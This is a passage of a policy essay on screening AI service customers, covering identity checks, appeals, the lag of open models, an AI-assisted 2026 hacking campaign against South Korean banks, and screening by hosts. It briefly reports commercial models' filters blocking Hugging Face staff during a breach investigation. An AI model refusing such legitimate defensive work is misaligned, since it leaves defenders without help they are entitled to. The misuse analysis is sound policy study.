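Kolas objects that somebody still has to check the ID at the start, so the data remains exposed there. This objection is strongest if a private company does the first check and keeps a copy. It is much weaker if the passport office issues the proof, because it already has the information and doesn't need to collect any new documents. Security consultant Paul Moore also claimed to have hacked a public version of the EU app in under two minutes.

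Proof of age alone does not give an AI service enough information. To stop a banned person from returning, the proof would also have to include a code that stays the same for that person at that service and means nothing elsewhere. This could work for ordinary accounts, but anonymous proofs are less suitable for restricted tiers, because a customer who wants help with penetration testing has to show a profession and an employer, and investigators may later need a name.

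None of the replies fully answers the objection for a service that collects documents from everyone. They are more convincing for a service that collects them from only some customers. In the invented example, a service that checked only applicants to the restricted tier would collect 20,000 passports instead of 10 million, and those applicants would at least get something in return for the risk.

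### How appeals work

Banned Claude users can appeal by logging in and filling in a form, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. A member of an organisation that Anthropic has paused can request a review with one click, and anyone who has received a warning can dispute it by email. Banned users can usually still export their data.

Anthropic sets no deadline for deciding appeals and says its replies currently take longer than normal. It received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. If each took 15 minutes to review, it would need about 110 full-time reviewers. A service that saves money by banning accounts automatically has to spend some of that money on correcting mistaken bans, or customers will have no effective way to appeal.

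The company's Safeguards team decides the appeals and also designs the systems that detect violations, so it is judging its own work. The 42,000 overturned bans show that the team sometimes admits mistakes, but a customer who loses an appeal cannot take it to anyone independent. One inexpensive improvement would be to have an outside reviewer reconsider a random sample of rejected appeals each year and publish how often the reviewer and the team disagreed.

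OpenAI gives customers less opportunity to contest a failed identity check, as a comparison of the main routes shows.

| | What the customer can do | Who decides | Published time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban from Claude | Submit a form | Anthropic's Safeguards team | None |
| Failed identity check on Claude | Try again, then submit a form | Software, then Anthropic's staff | None |
| Refusal by Anthropic's cyber programme | Apply again after seven days | Anthropic | Two days or two weeks for the two lower tiers, as targets |
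| Failed organisation check at OpenAI | Keep existing access, with no manual override | OpenAI's automated process | Not applicable |

Customers also need to know that something has happened before they can appeal. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with some safeguards that users could not see, and apologised within days (quoted in Willison, 2026). The company explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because people can probe them for weaknesses, while invisible ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. It concluded that invisibility was still "the wrong tradeoff". A low error rate does not help a customer who is affected by a mistake and never finds out, so the service should accept somewhat more false positives so that it can tell people about them.

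People who use Claude through someone else's app are in the weakest position. Anthropic warns API customers based on violations across the whole account, and it sends those warnings to the business that holds the account. If the business then loses access, an innocent user may know only that the app has stopped working. Only the app's maker can appeal, because the user has no account with Anthropic.

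## What screening can do when open models are available

When an AI service refuses someone, they can download an open-weight model instead. If most malicious users would do this, screening customers and requests mainly inconveniences honest people.

Uren (2026) made this argument in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, which discussed a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Uren took the warning to mean that governments no longer think it is possible to limit AI's offensive abilities to well-meaning users, and agreed with that view.

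A malicious user may not need to remove an open model's safeguards. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A weaker model that never refuses can be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one behind a filter, such as the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which completes almost no advanced cyber requests.

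Filters also hinder honest users. When Hugging Face's staff were investigating a break-in, commercial models blocked their requests, and they had to run an open model to finish. On this view, screening slows defenders without slowing attackers.

The objection's strength depends on how good the open alternative is and how many refused users would switch to it. Researchers have measured the quality of open models fairly well, but they have hardly studied how many users would switch.

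### How far behind open models are

In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its general index of ability. The difference in scores was similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open model in October, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months for slightly older open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so their figures don't show whether the lag grew again in the autumn.

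Estimates of how far open models lag can depend heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because developers tune their models to the public tests. If so, figures based on public tests understate the lag.

There is less evidence on biology. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on its cyber and biology tasks. But someone who gets a good answer about a pathogen still needs a laboratory and materials. A DNA supplier can check an order no matter which model helped plan it, although the screening rules don't cover some suppliers.

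Screening can help most against kinds of abuse for which open models are not yet good enough. Once they are good enough, a further lead by closed models makes no difference to that abuse. An open image model, for example, does not have to match the best closed one to produce a convincing sexual fake of a classmate, so the lag in months between open and closed models is the wrong measure for sexual images of real people.

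### The attacks on South Korean financial firms

Between late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several South Korean financial firms and stole customers' data. The US security company CrowdStrike identified servers behind the campaign (*Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*, 2026). *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) reports that financial regulators have confirmed hacking incidents at 16 companies, which exposed the personal information of roughly 100,000 people. CrowdStrike had not confirmed how many organisations the campaign affected, so the same attacker may not be responsible for all 16.

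The attacker used ARTEX, a free Chinese program that automates penetration testing. It connects to outside AI models such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026).

In this campaign, ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in sessions of Claude Code, which users can connect to other companies' models. *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that published accounts don't identify the model used in the remaining sessions. It is therefore unclear how much of the hacking, if any, involved Anthropic's own models.

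This attack supports the objection to screening. When Moon asked what AI had enabled the relatively unskilled attacker to do, CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers answered, "All of it." The attacker did not need a trusted access programme or, as far as anyone has reported, one of the most capable closed models.

Withdrawing ARTEX afterwards also achieved little. The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) reported that its developer stopped updating it on 8 October and made it closed-source, citing misuse. But English and Korean versions based on the old code remained available. Three weeks later, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described another group that had combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and a second commercial model, though that campaign may have begun before the withdrawal.

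Other facts favour screening. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a company that resells model access, rather than by running the model on a private computer. If so, at least one business handled the requests and could have checked them. The attacker also used Grok, a commercial model. The attacker appears to have relied on intermediaries even though capable open models were free to download.

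Those intermediaries might not have cooperated, since an unofficial reseller has little reason to look for hackers among its customers. DeepSeek may have seen only the reseller's account. Screening would have required either a willing reseller or a developer able to recognise an attack in its customers' combined traffic.

The attacker also carelessly left chat histories and configuration files in open folders on their own servers, where CrowdStrike found them. In one chat, the user had asked for a CV and given an age of 26, a university and a home town in China's Guangdong province. These details gave investigators a lead, but CrowdStrike could not confirm that they belonged to the attacker, and the birth date in the files did not match the age. *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the authorities had not named or charged anyone by 8 October.

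This carelessness is weaker evidence for screening than it appears. A security company found the files on the attacker's servers, and none of the published accounts mentions an AI service that refused, flagged or reported this customer. Someone running an open model without an intermediary could have made the same mistake.

The case isn't an example of displacement either, because nobody has reported that a screened service first turned the attacker away. It shows that a person with little skill could do serious damage with lightly guarded tools, and that this person found it easier to rent a model than to run one.

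It also shows that the banks had a cheaper defence. Meyers blamed the break-ins on poor security in the systems that the attacker entered, which included a loan inquiry service for brokers and a mobile work system for employees, but not the banks' core systems. Fixing those weaknesses would have helped against any attacker, with or without AI.

### What defenders can do with a few months

If open models are six months behind in cybersecurity, screening can keep each new ability away from most attackers for about six months. The delay recurs with each new generation of models, so screening can be useful even though no single ability stays restricted for long. Developers can lengthen the delay by giving defenders access before the public, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing.

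The delay helps only if defenders act during it. A company that updates its software every week can benefit from a six-month lead, but a hospital that hasn't updated its equipment for years probably cannot. A lead would not have helped the Korean firms much if they never tested the systems the attacker entered.

Even a prompt fix can create a new risk, because developers of open-source software often publish fixes before everyone can install them, and an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A closed model might find a flaw first, but software makers also have to deliver fixes much faster to keep that advantage.

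A delay of a few months helps less in biology. Governments would need years to build vaccine factories or improve ventilation in public buildings, so delaying a dangerous ability by six months would leave most of that work undone. Several such delays in a row would help more, but only if governments used the time to do the work.

Nobody knows whether the gap will last. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that this depends more on economics than on ability, because developers need revenue to keep investing. It also identifies an area that closed developers could dominate, partly by training models directly on feedback from their users.

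But the copying campaigns that Anthropic reported could narrow the gap between open and closed models by letting open developers learn from closed models' answers. Customer screening that stops such copying may therefore slow the progress of open models, a benefit missing from the objection. Nobody has measured how much the copying narrows the gap.

### How hard it is to do without a service

A large model is easy to download, but very few people can run one at home. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Even with each parameter compressed to half a byte, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes of memory, enough to fill about 44 home graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each.

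Smaller open models need far less equipment than large ones but are further behind the best closed models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier. A person with a good gaming computer might therefore be up to a year behind the best closed models, while someone willing to rent a large open model is only a few months behind.

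The cost of buying hardware is an obstacle for a lone offender, but not for a government or a well-funded criminal group. People can also avoid this cost by renting. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open models were much cheaper to run than closed ones in the UK institute's cyber tests.

Many offenders seem to choose convenience. People who want sexual images of someone they know could use an open image model, yet many go to websites that make them. Even the state-sponsored group that Anthropic exposed in 2025 used Claude Code, although Anthropic could monitor its activity and close its accounts.

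These examples come from a biased sample, though. AI companies can report only on people who used their services. An offender who ran an open model on a private computer and secured the files properly would not appear in the evidence. Convenience clearly matters to many offenders, but it's impossible to tell from the known cases how many.

### A worked example of displacement

Suppose 100 people want to use AI to cause harm. Sixty start at a screened service and the other 40 start somewhere without checks. The screened services stop half of the 60, or 30 people. Half of those 30 then get the help they want elsewhere. Screening has therefore prevented 15 of the 100 from getting help:

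100 × 0.6 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 15

All these numbers are invented. The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Pessimistic value | People prevented | Optimistic value | People prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who start at a screened service | 40% | 10 | 80% | 20 |
| Share of those people whom the service stops | 30% | 9 | 70% | 21 |
| Share of stopped people who succeed elsewhere | 90% | 3 | 10% | 27 |

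The share of stopped users who succeed elsewhere matters most, mainly because it is the least certain. In the formula, changing it by ten percentage points has the same effect as changing the share whom the service stops by ten points. But services can estimate the share they stop by running undercover tests, and they can improve it themselves. Nobody has measured how many stopped users succeed elsewhere, so a wider range is reasonable for that share. If it were 90%, even a perfect check at the screened services would prevent only 6 people from succeeding.

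Displacement also varies with the offender. A teenager who impulsively requests a fake nude of a classmate may give up when refused. A capable state hacking group almost certainly won't, so screening offers little protection against it. Screening probably stops many more amateurs than professionals, which can still make it worthwhile when amateurs cause much of the harm, as with image abuse.

People who switch to an open model may also get worse help. If the open model fails in a fifth of the cases where the closed one would have succeeded, 3 of the 15 people who switched fail, which raises the total prevented from 15 to 18. This benefit disappears for a given kind of misuse once open models are good enough for it.

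Police could help measure displacement. When they examine a suspect's devices, they could record whether an AI service had refused the suspect and what the suspect did next. A few hundred such records would replace the guess in the last row of the table with a rough estimate, at least for offenders who get caught.

### Screening where open models run

The example assumes no checks outside the screened services, but many people who use an open model rent it from a hosting company. Suppose that 30 of the 40 people who started elsewhere used such a host, as did 10 of the 15 who switched. If hosts also stopped half of these 40 host users, and half of those stopped still succeeded somewhere else, host screening would keep another 10 people from succeeding, for a total of 25. Most of the gain would come from people who never approached a screened service.

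*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) found significant gaps in how the EU's AI Act and its code of practice deal with open models. Developers of open models would find it hard to fulfil a duty to prevent misuse, because they lose control over a model when they release it. A host still controls the copy it runs, so screening by hosts could help fill these gaps.

Feldman and colleagues have proposed that hosts of biological design models verify researchers and screen results. Hosts of general-purpose models could do much the same by requiring accounts, filtering requests and looking for patterns over time. They could also use the kind of probe that Anthropic runs on Claude's internal activity, which takes little compute, because hosts can access the model itself, not just its answers. Each model would need its own probe, which its developer is best placed to build.

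Screening by companies that rent out bare servers would achieve less, because they often can't see what a customer runs. Infrastructure companies may not know about misuse even when it is public. Bot Mutiny summarises a study of 88 sites that host AI-generated intimate images of people who had not consented. Google, one of the infrastructure providers in the study, said it could not investigate without the specific domains.

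A threshold based on computing power, like the one Egan and Heim proposed, would not solve this problem, because an attacker running a trained model may need no more computing power than a small start-up. The 2024 US proposal to identify foreign cloud customers would give investigators a name to trace after an attack, but would seldom give the cloud provider a reason to refuse a customer beforehand.

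### Objections from open-source developers

Developers who build on open models have reasons to oppose screening by hosts. They chose open models largely to be free of another company's restrictions. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) lists easier collaboration and the ability to adapt a model among the advantages of open models. A host that applied the same filters as Anthropic or OpenAI would also block the same legitimate work. Hugging Face ran its open model on its own computers, so host screening would not have affected it, but a smaller company in the same position would probably have had to rent computers from a host.

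Monitoring customers over time also raises privacy concerns. A law firm may rent an open model because the host promises not to store its documents. To monitor the firm, the host would have to break that promise or adopt something like the arrangements OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026, in which the customer keeps the data. Those arrangements are expensive to build, and a small host could not easily copy them.

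The costs of screening would also fall unevenly. A large cloud company can pay for reviewers and classifiers, while a university that hosts a model for its students may shut the service down. Closed developers would gain from rules that made their open competitors harder to use, so open-source developers have reason to be suspicious when those companies ask for such rules.

The most practical difficulty is that developers constantly modify open models. A customer may upload a version trained for medical records or Korean law, and a probe built for the original model may not work on it. A filter that reads only the text would still work, but it would cost more. A host that had to test every version before running it could not offer the service at a reasonable price.

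These arguments are good ones against treating every open model as dangerous, but weaker against checks limited to the few open models that match recent frontier systems in cybersecurity or biology. A host could offer small models without checks and let anyone use the large ones for ordinary work. It could ask for identification only when a customer wanted sustained help with dual-use tasks, and accept verification already completed elsewhere. A security team would then have to pass one check instead of working with a filter it couldn't remove.

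Even limited checks would work only if most hosts adopted them. In Sentinel Bio's model of DNA screening, the benefits stay small until more than half of suppliers take part. AI hosts can open in another country more easily than DNA companies can, and customers can switch hosts within minutes because every host can offer the same AI model. The developer of a closed model can refuse to supply a careless reseller, but once a model's weights are public, its developer can't cut off a host's access to them.
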